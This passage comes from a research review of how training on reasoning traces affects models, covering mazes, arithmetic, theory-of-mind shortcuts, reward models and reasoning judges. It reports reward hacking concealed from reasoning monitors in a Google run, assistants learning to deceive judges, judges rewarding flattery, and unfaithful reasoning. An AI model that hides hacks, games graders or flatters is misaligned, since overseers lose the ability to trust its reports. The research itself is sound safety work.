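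An experiment with a smaller training set fits this account. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped some of the logs but recovered when they swapped all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces. A model trained on a mixture may also learn to use its log and then often be misled by it.

The result didn't hold for Qwen3-8B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text. When it was fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes without loops, correct traces led to higher scores than swapped ones on all five kinds of test maze. In the mazes with long corridors, the scores were 99.3% with correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with answers only. On caves they were 53.4%, 38.1% and 61.5%. Swapped traces did worse than answer-only training on four of the five kinds of maze. The paper describes these results as largely consistent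 with the earlier ones because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the model before fine-tuning, but answer-only training is the fairer comparison.

### Questions with the answer in the text

The same research group tested wrong traces on ordinary language in Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*.

Each training trace had two parts: the type of question, and the fact in the supplied text that answers it. The wrong traces had the wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the right final answer. One question was who else employed a man while he worked at a certain university. A model trained on wrong traces cited a job he had held several years earlier at an air force college, but still gave the correct answer, a museum.

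The table shows accuracy in percent on three datasets. CoTemp contains questions about events that overlap in time, MARCO uses real search queries, and bAbI consists of short reasoning puzzles.

| Dataset and model | Answer-only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
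| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on wrong traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lost in the other four, including the only one with a larger model. Answer-only training beat correct traces in five, so the models mostly didn't need a trace for these questions. Models trained on wrong traces also wrote more accurate ones at test time. On CoTemp, models trained on wrong facts still cited the right fact for 57 to 75% of questions.

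### What separates the tasks

The number of steps that must happen in order probably matters most. Harder iGSM problems have longer chains of steps, and a model can do only so much calculation before it has to write something down. The unfamiliar mazes had different layouts but the same grid size, and the questions about texts mainly required finding one fact. Puduppully and colleagues offer this explanation for the difference between their results and the maze results. They also cite earlier work in which meaningless filler tokens nearly matched real reasoning on a task whose steps could run in parallel, but didn't replace ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

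The form of the answer may matter too. An iGSM answer is a single number, so a model with a useless trace has to do the whole calculation before writing that number. A path through a maze is a long list of moves, and the model can keep calculating as it writes them. Qwen3-8B scored highly after training on answers alone, which shows that a capable model can find many paths this way.

Valmeekam and colleagues did test mazes that required longer searches, but only with a model trained on correct logs. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on searches of familiar length to 16.2% on the longest. If the number of steps is what matters, a model trained on swapped logs should do even worse on those mazes, but if errors in long logs are the main problem, it might do better.

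The models also started with different amounts of knowledge. The maze models trained from scratch had 500,000 examples to learn which cells are next to each other and what a path looks like, and they could learn both from logs of other mazes. The iGSM models were trained on about a hundred times as many problems, so they could learn the general features of the task without traces. This could explain why irrelevant traces were much better than none for the small maze models but not for Qwen3-8B or the iGSM models.

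### Solutions that end in the wrong answer

Swapped traces are an extreme case, and developers more often have to decide what to do with a relevant solution that contains a mistake. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model write 64 solutions to each training problem, then made one dataset from solutions with right answers and another from solutions with wrong ones. They fine-tuned smaller models on each dataset and compared them with models trained on human-written solutions.

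On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after training on correct model-written ones and 40% after training on incorrect model-written ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19%. The benefit of incorrect solutions on MATH is doubtful, because the model also scored 17% without this training when its prompt included four worked examples. The scores after training are the best test scores from each run, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

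Correctness mattered more in Countdown, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach an exact target. Gemma-2-2B scored 36% after training on right solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones, and two other models showed similar gaps.

Chandra and colleagues propose that the wrong solutions helped partly because they resembled text the smaller model would write itself. Before training, Gemma-2-2B's loss was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on the model-written ones. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH rose from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's score rose from 30% to 37%.

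They also suggest that many solutions with wrong answers are mostly correct. They read ten solutions with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. Of ten solutions with right answers, four had fundamental flaws. In one, the larger model counted the same combinations of school courses more than once but still got the correct total of nine.

Familiar wording isn't enough on its own, however. The researchers asked the larger model for thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its right ones. Gemma-2-2B's score on MATH fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions rose:

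| Share of flawed solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The fully flawed set was about as familiar to the model as the correct solutions, with a starting loss of 0.59 compared with 0.57. The difference in scores most likely came from the quality of the reasoning, since familiarity doesn't explain it.

### Can reinforcement learning repair the damage?

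Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can undo training on bad solutions. They put six kinds of error into GSM8K solutions, such as a wrong operator or a made-up number, and carried each error through the later steps. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the dataset. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right in at least one of two attempts.

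After fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.61% with correct solutions and averaged 13.80% when every solution contained an error. Reinforcement learning brought both to about 60%. Even the worst of the 361 versions ended up within two points of the version with no errors.

Before reinforcement learning, the most harmful type of corruption was correct steps followed by a wrong answer, perhaps because it trains the model to contradict its own calculation. The least harmful was wrong steps followed by the right answer.

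Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on eight three-line examples of addition, all wrong. One gave the sum of 655 and 115 as 26. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 69.30%, compared with 60.93% for a model that started from eight correct examples and 35.00% for one that had no fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning taught the model the form of a solution, and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason.

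Much of the gain may have come from formatting answers so that the scoring program could read them. The program accepted an answer only if it followed a fixed marker, and the model without fine-tuning wrote badly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem, that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the others scored less than ten percentage points higher. The experiments cover only one small model and one dataset. This kind of repair also needs an answer key, which many ethical dilemmas lack.

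Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without improving its reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues used it on a model they had trained on correct logs of mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of that kind, the model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

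## Can a model write out reasoning and still answer by a shortcut?

Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. Reasoning can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model might accurately report the insult in a post but base its label on the username. In the iGSM experiments, some correct answers came with invalid reasoning, which suggests that models sometimes don't use the steps they write. But many of those answers were right by luck, so a more direct test is needed.

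### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

Someone who reads a trace can check that the steps are right and that the answer agrees with them. That doesn't show that the model used the steps, because a model that worked out the answer directly could write the same text. A stronger test is to alter a step and let the model continue from there. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, did this with problems of the form

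a × b − c → d − c → answer

where d is the product of a and b, and only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. For 2 × 9 − 19, the correct step is 18 − 19 and the correct answer is 96. Suppose a tester changes the 18 to 30. A model that uses the step will now answer 11, and a model that skips it will still answer 96.

They define the two extremes by what the model answers when it sees a question q followed by a step s:

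- In stepwise reasoning, the answer is the value of s, whatever q is.
- In skip-step reasoning, the answer is the value of q, whatever s is.

Their main measure is the non-flip rate, the share of test questions on which the model's most probable answer stays the same when they replace d with a random number. A rate near 0 means that the answer depends on the step, and a rate near 1 means that it doesn't.

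This kind of test can wrongly fail a model or wrongly pass one. A capable model may detect the altered step, recalculate and keep its answer, even if it normally relies on what it writes. The test also covers only the link between the step and the answer. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C" to a prompt, which can sway a model towards C. The model might then write an argument for C and base its answer on it. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the model would pass even though its reasoning never mentioned the professor. To catch this, a tester also has to change the cue and check whether the trace mentions its influence.

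### Errors in the training steps

Wang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million of these problems. When all the training examples were correct, the models' non-flip rate was close to zero, so they were using the step. The models could have reached the same loss by working from the question instead, because both methods give the same answer in error-free data.

The researchers think training favoured the simpler calculation, since d − c takes one operation and a × b − c takes two. To check that the order wasn't responsible, they swapped the two expressions, putting the simple one in the question and the complicated one in the step. The model still took its answer from the simple expression, which now meant ignoring the step. The step was partly guesswork in this layout, because many pairs of numbers have the same product. A model may ignore even error-free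 traces if it can get the answer more easily from the question.

They then added errors, replacing a number in some of the questions and d in some of the steps, but kept the answers that were right for the original numbers. With errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps, a model that relies on the step can get about 90% of answers right, while one that works from the question can get about 99%. Training went through four stages:

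1. The model learned where the symbols go.
2. It took its answers from the step and reached about 90% accuracy.
3. It began comparing the step with the question. When they disagreed, it spread its probability almost evenly over all the possible answers.
4. It ignored the step, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

How far a model got depended on where the errors were:

| Questions with errors | Steps with errors | How the model answered at the end of training |
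|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | From the question, ignoring the step |
| 10% | 10% | From both, with great uncertainty when they disagreed |
| 10% | 1% | From the step |

Over a wider range of settings, the non-flip rate stayed near zero until errors in the steps passed a threshold, then rose steeply. That threshold was higher when the question was harder to solve directly. A five-layer model learned to skip the step much sooner than a three-layer one. Runs with different random seeds also reached the stages at different times and sometimes ended in different stages.

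These experiments matter for how developers select training data, because filters like STaR's let through examples with wrong steps and right answers, which taught these models to skip the steps. The thresholds won't carry over to large language models, which often face longer chains of steps that are much harder to skip.

### A shortcut inside the arithmetic

In another experiment, the problems took the form

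(a − b) × c → d × c → answer

with some additions in place of subtractions, and only the remainder after dividing by 38 counted. When c is 19, the answer depends only on whether a − b is even. A difference of 12 gives 12 × 19 = 228, which is exactly six times 38, so the answer is 0. A difference of 13 gives 247, which leaves 19. A model can tell whether a − b is even by checking whether a and b are both even or both odd, so it doesn't need to calculate the difference. When c is 0, the answer is always 0.

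Wang and colleagues treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of c, and trained models on data with errors in 1% of questions and 10% of steps. They conclude that the models skipped the step more readily on shortcut questions. One sentence in the paper says the non-flip rate was lower on those questions, which would mean the models skipped it less readily, but the figure caption and the appendix results support the paper's conclusion.

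However, the comparison exaggerates the effect, because the right answer to a shortcut question often stays the same when the step changes. If c is 0, replacing d never changes the answer. If c is 19, half of the replacements leave it unchanged, and if c is 2, one in 19 does. Even a model that always used its step would have a non-flip rate of about 52% on the shortcut questions, compared with about 8% on questions with all values of c. The researchers' other measure, how often a right answer follows a wrong step, has the same problem.

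A fairer test would keep c at 19 and replace even values of d with odd ones. If the step changes from 12 to 13, a model that uses the step must change its answer from 0 to 19. The experiment as run shows how a shortcut can make a step unnecessary, but it doesn't measure how much more often the models skipped the step as a result.

### Stories with leaked answers

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that larger models can also learn shortcuts while writing out their reasoning. They studied theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. A typical question describes someone leaving a room before an object is moved, then asks where that person will look for it.

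A model can guess the answers to many questions in ExploreToM, a popular dataset, without considering anyone's beliefs. For questions that ask "in which room", which make up 58% of the dataset, naming the only room in the story or the one it emphasises most is right 98% of the time. For the rest, naming the last container mentioned is right 72% of the time. Together, the two rules give the right answer to 87% of the questions.

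Zhong and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ExploreToM in three ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on answers alone. The other two used reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, either with reasoning before the answer or without it. They then tested the models on Hi-ToM, a different dataset with questions about nested beliefs. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | 3B, ExploreToM | 3B, Hi-ToM | 7B, ExploreToM | 7B, Hi-ToM |
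|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 38.5 | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Answer-only fine-tuning | 96.4 | 32.5 | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 95.8 | 32.0 | 96.1 | 34.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 93.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 | 35.3 |

Models trained with each of the three methods scored very well on ExploreToM but worse than the untrained model on Hi-ToM. Writing out reasoning made almost no difference. The reward depended only on the answer and the format, so a correct answer in the right format received the same reward whether the reasoning was incoherent or followed each character's beliefs.

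The traces also got worse. When Zhong and colleagues had language models rate their logical consistency, the score fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after. For example, a model trained on Hi-ToM was asked where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks some beans are. It worked out what Jack would believe from where he had been, then gave that as the answer without considering what Emma or Nathan knew.

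Hi-ToM can also be answered by a shortcut. The answer is usually the object's location when the person named first in the chain of beliefs leaves the scene, and this rule gets 95% overall. The trained model did better on the most deeply nested questions (over 95%) than on the simpler ones (89.5%), which would be strange if it were working through each person's beliefs. A high score on Hi-ToM is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons about beliefs. The low scores after training on ExploreToM still show that what the models had learned didn't transfer.

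To find better data, the researchers audited eight datasets, four of which passed. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules based on a sample of questions, turned each rule into a short program, and ran it on other questions. They rejected a dataset if any rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if superficial features such as option length were too closely associated with the right answer.

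Reasoning helped on those four. On OpenToM, a set of questions about short stories, the 7B model scored 46.4% before training, 83.1% after answer-only fine-tuning, 78.7% after reinforcement learning without reasoning and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with it. Reasoning therefore added about ten points to reinforcement learning, whereas on ExploreToM it had lowered the same model's score by about two. When the researchers edited a detail that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike", accuracy fell to 81.2% for the model that reasoned and 66.0% for the answer-only model. On ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations that neither model had trained on, the reasoning model scored 70.4%, the untrained model 67.5% and the answer-only model 56.8%.

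These results suggest that the model's reasoning was useful, but they don't establish that it was faithful. Language models rated the new traces 8.3 for logical consistency and 9.4 for faithfulness, but reading a trace alone doesn't show what determined the answer. Zhong and colleagues also removed the final answers from the traces and gave the rest to the untrained model, whose accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 74.7%. The traces must therefore contain useful information, though the model that wrote them might not have relied on it. In about 15% of the trained model's errors, it reasoned correctly and then chose the wrong option.

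Fine-tuning used only answers as targets, and the reinforcement learning models developed their own reasoning, so neither kind of training used written traces as targets. Fine-tuning on good traces might have worked better on the leaky dataset, because the loss would have penalised traces that left out the characters' beliefs. But the model might still have taken its answer from the last container mentioned.

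### The pull of shortcut examples

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* that adding reasoning traces does not fix the underlying problem. Each training example pulls the model's weights in some direction, called its gradient. Examples that a shortcut can solve pull the weights towards that shortcut, and they think this pull still dominates when the targets contain reasoning. They propose changing the gradients instead.

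Their method needs a validation set on which the shortcut doesn't work. For each training example it calculates two numbers:

- A is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and the average gradient on the validation set. It is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
- R is the share of the example's gradient, measured token by token, that comes from the answer and not from the reasoning.

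A low A or a high R counts as a sign of a shortcut. With the settings Cao and colleagues chose, the score and the resulting weight are

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so it counts 17% as much as an example with a score of zero. The method also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. If R is too high, it halves the part that comes from the answer tokens. If A is too low, it removes the part that lies along the validation gradient, which stops the example from undoing progress on the validation set. When A is between 0 and 0.3, though, the removed part would have helped.

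The method was tested on three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether the first number is at least 5. In the training data, 70% of examples followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
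|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 68.8 | 19.4 |
| Weights only | 75.2 | 40.1 |
| Edited gradients only | 73.5 | 40.5 |
| Both | 92.5 | 87.9 |

The best of the eleven existing methods in the comparison reached 76.0% and 47.7%. The gains are large, but their exact size is uncertain because the paper's search for good settings gave 87.6% and 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings as in the main result. The model had only 3.2 million parameters, and the validation set contained 500 examples that followed only the true rule. To build such a set for a real task, a developer would have to know the shortcut, or at least have a trustworthy source of data without it.

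Cao and colleagues never compared training with and without traces, so their claim about traces is untested. It is partly right, because the gradient of a target with reasoning is the sum of a part from the reasoning and a part from the answer, and the answer part can still push the model towards a cue. But the answer now comes after the trace, so the model can also learn to predict it from the trace. The error-free arithmetic experiments show that training can teach a model to do this when reading the step is easier than working from the question. That may not stop the model from relying on a cue as easy to spot as the "@" sign.

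### Penalising what a model writes

Training can also make reasoning less faithful when rewards or penalties apply to the text of the reasoning itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers didn't intend, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

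Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end, so the drop in vocabulary overstates how much it concealed. But if the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the wording would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

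Google also looked at a comparable run with the model's thoughts hidden, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in hacking, which could have happened anyway because hacking earned reward.

A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer using the hack or by no longer mentioning it. If it uses the hack without mentioning it, it still collects the reward, so reinforcement learning will favour this behaviour whenever the hack itself goes undetected. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

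Supervised fine-tuning on good examples instead raises the probability of both honest reasoning and the honest action that follows from it. It doesn't reward hacks or penalize admitting to them, so the Google case isn't evidence that good examples teach concealment. The case does show that the wording of a model's reasoning can improve while its conduct gets worse, which could also happen after fine-tuning. A model trained on thousands of principled explanations will write fewer suspicious ones whether or not its actions have changed, so developers have to measure the actions separately.

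The difference between the two methods also depends on how developers choose the examples. If they collect a model's own attempts and can detect hacking only when the reasoning mentions it, the attempts they keep will include hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. Fine-tuning on those attempts will encourage concealment, much as the penalty did. SkillFactory's filter against the word "hint" is a mild version of this, since it keeps hinted traces that don't acknowledge the hint. The pressure to conceal can also return if developers fine-tune on good examples and then use reinforcement learning with a grader that reads the reasoning.

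## Are judges and reward models less biased when trained to give reasons?

Developers often have no answer key for an assistant's responses, so they train another model to grade them. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers usually train it on preference labels, each of which records which of two responses, A or B, a person or a stronger model preferred. The standard method turns a difference in scores into a probability:

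P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reward model scores responses, and a one-point lead over another response means a predicted 73% chance of being preferred to it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and reinforcement learning then teaches an assistant to write responses that score highly. The labels don't record why a response won. If the winners tend to be longer, better formatted or more flattering, the reward model can fit the labels by rewarding those features, and the assistant will learn to produce them.

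Some preference data contains a cue as strong as the usernames in the offensive posts. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined Skywork, a popular set of about 80,000 comparisons. They found that in roughly 30% of it, mostly maths and code, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, while the accepted responses did not. They left that part out of their own training data.

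### Lists, jargon and flattery

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five biases in four reward models trained on Skywork data. For each bias, they used a language model to write two versions of a response to each of 100 questions, one of which exaggerated a single feature. For example, the flattering answer to a question about exercise began by praising the user for asking. Three people then compared each pair.

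The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of those pairs. They differed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The average rate of difference across all five features was 39.4%.

The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs because they preferred flattery in different cases. General-purpose language models acting as judges had a much clearer bias, choosing the flattering version 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

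The training labels were part of the cause. In a sample of the Skywork data, when only one of two responses used a list, that response was labelled as the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

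Attempts to remove a bias can overshoot. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a right and a wrong answer to a maths problem, then made the right one nearly three times as long. An older model became more likely to pick the right answer, but several of the newest became less likely to, probably because their developers had curated the training data to discourage long responses. All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to right answers lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

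### Training a judge to write a critique first

An ordinary reward model scores a response directly. A judge with reasoning first writes a critique and then gives a score or names a winner, so its verdict can depend on the critique.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways researchers were already training judges to give reasons in 2024. Some trained reward models to write a critique before producing a score, as in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner and colleagues, 2024). Others trained judges on pairs of reasoning traces in which one trace was marked as better. Chen and colleagues list the Critique-out-Loud model at 82.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a judge picks the preferred response. That score measures agreement with labels, so it doesn't show whether the critiques reduced any bias.

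Chen and colleagues built their own judges, also called RM-R1, in two stages:

1. They gave a stronger model about 8,700 comparisons along with the right verdicts, and had it write a justification for each. They fine-tuned the judge on the justification followed by the verdict.
2. They used reinforcement learning on about 64,000 comparisons, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one.

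For a maths or coding question, the judge solves the problem before comparing the responses. For other questions, it writes a weighted list of criteria and applies them. The training has two weaknesses also seen in other tasks. The stronger model could see the answer when it wrote its justifications, and the second stage rewards a correct verdict even when the critique is poor.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to assess a critique by reading it. The judge compared two lists of sickle-cell symptoms, giving accuracy the most weight, and marked down the first list for including vision loss, which it called untypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so this objection was wrong. The judge preferred the second list, which was also longer, so a judge that favoured length would have reached the same verdict.

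J1 trains a judge with reinforcement learning, without giving it written critiques to imitate. Whitehouse and colleagues built 22,000 pairs of responses in which they knew which was better, for instance by pairing a good response with one written for a distorted version of the question. Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts led it to develop its own reasoning.

### Agreement with labels

The fairest test in *RM-R1* used the same 32-billion-parameter model and the same roughly 9,000 comparisons for both training methods. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 76.6% with answer-only training and 79.2% when training included justifications. Most of the difference came from one benchmark, RMB, where accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.0%, while on RewardBench it rose from 88.8% to 89.0%.

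J1 training improved the 70-billion-parameter model's judgments of correctness more than its agreement with people. Its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on responses with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on human preferences. A score-only reward model with 27 billion parameters, trained on about ten times as many comparisons, reached 68.3% on human preferences. The smaller J1 model gained about four points on both tests.

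A judge that agrees more with human labels isn't necessarily less biased. If the people who supplied the labels favoured lists or flattery, the judge can increase its agreement by favouring the same things.

### Length, formatting and position

Reasoning judges do better than most score-only models on tests of style bias. The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) presents right and wrong responses in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. The right response has the more elaborate style in the "easy" comparisons and the less elaborate style in the "hard" ones (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). As with the easy and hard inference questions, a wide gap in accuracy between the two suggests that a judge relies on style. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best struggled to beat guessing when the style was misleading. The table shows accuracy in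 percent for some of the judges that Chen and colleagues compared.

| Judge | Easy | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B, score only | 91.8 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B, score only | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B, score only | 81.0 | 56.1 | 24.9 |
| RM-R1-32B, from an ordinary model | 86.3 | 70.4 | 15.9 |
| RM-R1-32B, from a reasoning model | 89.5 | 76.7 | 12.8 |

These judges differ in much more than whether they give reasons. The first RM-R1 judge in the table had an answer-only counterpart, trained from the same base model on the full data, which scored 75.4% on RM-Bench overall. The best score-only model scored 70.9%, so the base model may partly explain the smaller gap. The paper doesn't split the counterpart's score into easy and hard comparisons, so it is unclear how much the reasons reduced style bias. Whitehouse and colleagues report only overall scores on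 this benchmark, so J1's effect on style bias is also unknown.

The J1 study measured position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever response comes first or second. Llama-3.1-8B changed its verdict on 44.1% of the checkable comparisons when the responses swapped places, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. J1 training lowered this to 36.8%, and rewarding the judge only when it was right in both orders lowered it further to 28.7%. Rewarding consistency therefore reduced the bias by about as much as the rest of the training had. The study didn't include a judge trained on verdicts alone, so we can't tell how much of the first improvement came from reasoning.

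Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested several biases directly by switching one model's reasoning on and off. They measured how consistent the model, Qwen3-4B, kept its verdict after an irrelevant change. With reasoning on, consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the researchers swapped the order of the responses, from 73.9% to 83.5% when they padded the worse response, and from 86.6% to 91.8% when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one response. Reasoning also made the judge more accurate, by nearly 19 points on the difficult chat questions. The gains in consistency needn't mean that the judge had learned to ignore the cues, because a judge that favors one response more strongly is less likely to change its verdict.

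False claims about majority opinion did far more damage in another study. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) added such claims to comparisons from four preference datasets. On one dataset, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. The paper says reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias, but its figures show the opposite for models from the same family. Averaged over the four datasets, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 21 points and DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, lost about 33. GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason explicitly, lost only 7, so differences between model families mattered more than reasoning did.

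Reasoning may also introduce a new bias. Wang and colleagues found that placing a phrase such as "wait, let me think about it" between two options made reasoning models much more likely to choose the second. They attribute this to training that favours text resembling reasoning.

Both studies used general reasoning models, so they measured the effect of reasoning at test time, not the effect of training a judge on critiques. Neither measured flattery, nor did the experiments with RM-R1 and J1. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for flattery, which is some cause for concern because one of their three general-purpose judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a reasoning model.

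### When an assistant trains against the judge

A judge's small mistakes matter more once an assistant is trained to get high scores from it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained some smaller judges to predict only the score. They trained others to reproduce the large model's reasoning and then the score, and then trained these further with reinforcement learning. On a fixed test set, the two kinds of judge differed only modestly in how well they agreed with the large model.

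Assistants trained against a score-only judge earned higher and higher rewards from that judge, but the large model's scores for them eventually fell. With a reasoning judge, the large model's scores rose too. Giving the score-only judges written criteria from the large model didn't produce the same benefit, and reasoning judges trained without the large model's traces did worse than those trained with them.

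But the assistants trained with reasoning judges got their high scores by learning to deceive the judges. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The reasoning judges had evidently learned the large model's standards well enough that an assistant trained with them could exploit the large model's weaknesses. High scores from a second judge are therefore poor evidence that an assistant has improved if the same trick works on both judges.

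### A rubric that rewarded flattery

A developer can also break the reward into parts that people can inspect. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 separately scored behaviours, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w₈₉ × score₈₉

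They asked a model to rank responses with guidance from the constitution, then set the weights to the values that best predicted its rankings. They did this separately for three models.

The constitution discourages flattery, but the weight for flattery was positive when fitted to Gemma 3's rankings. It was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Suppose, for example, that accuracy has a weight of 1, and one response scores 3 for accuracy and 2 for flattery while another scores 4 and 0. The flattering response wins by 4.2 to 4 if flattery has a weight of 0.6, but loses by 1.8 to 4 if the weight is −0.6.

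A positive weight doesn't prove that Gemma scored responses higher because they were flattering, since those responses might have had some other merit that the rubric missed. Training an assistant on that reward would still have encouraged it to flatter.

Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. They added a penalty for flattery, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt from a fixed set, and fine-tuned the models on those responses. They then asked each model to rate the same piece of writing after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Stronger penalties made the difference between the two ratings smaller. This held for all three models, and for written arguments as well as the poems and maths solutions used in training. Some difference remained, partly because the model scoring the rubric made mistakes. The researchers also fitted the weights under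 a rule that no undesirable behaviour could have a positive weight, and report similar results.

Gemma had the principle against flattery available when it ranked the responses, but the resulting reward still favoured flattery. Stating the principle did not ensure that Gemma's judgments followed it, whereas changing the reward did change behaviour. Similarly, J1's position bias fell further when the reward required consistency. A judge can also name the right criteria in its critique without basing its verdict on them.

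Enforcing one principle, such as brevity, can create other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B against a reward model with an added penalty for every token. Its responses became shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. None of the 30 published bias fixes they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that the fix had removed a bias rather than replaced it with another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select responses, then checking length, confidence, flattery and correctness together in the resulting responses.

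## Do models behave better when trained on the reasons for good conduct?

An assistant that can read a company's email and send messages may do harm that nobody asked for. Developers test for this with honeypot evaluations, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues used three of these evaluations to test which training data makes Claude behave better. Examples of good conduct helped far more when the responses also reasoned well about the ethics of the choice. But those responses differed in other ways too, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasoning.

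### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

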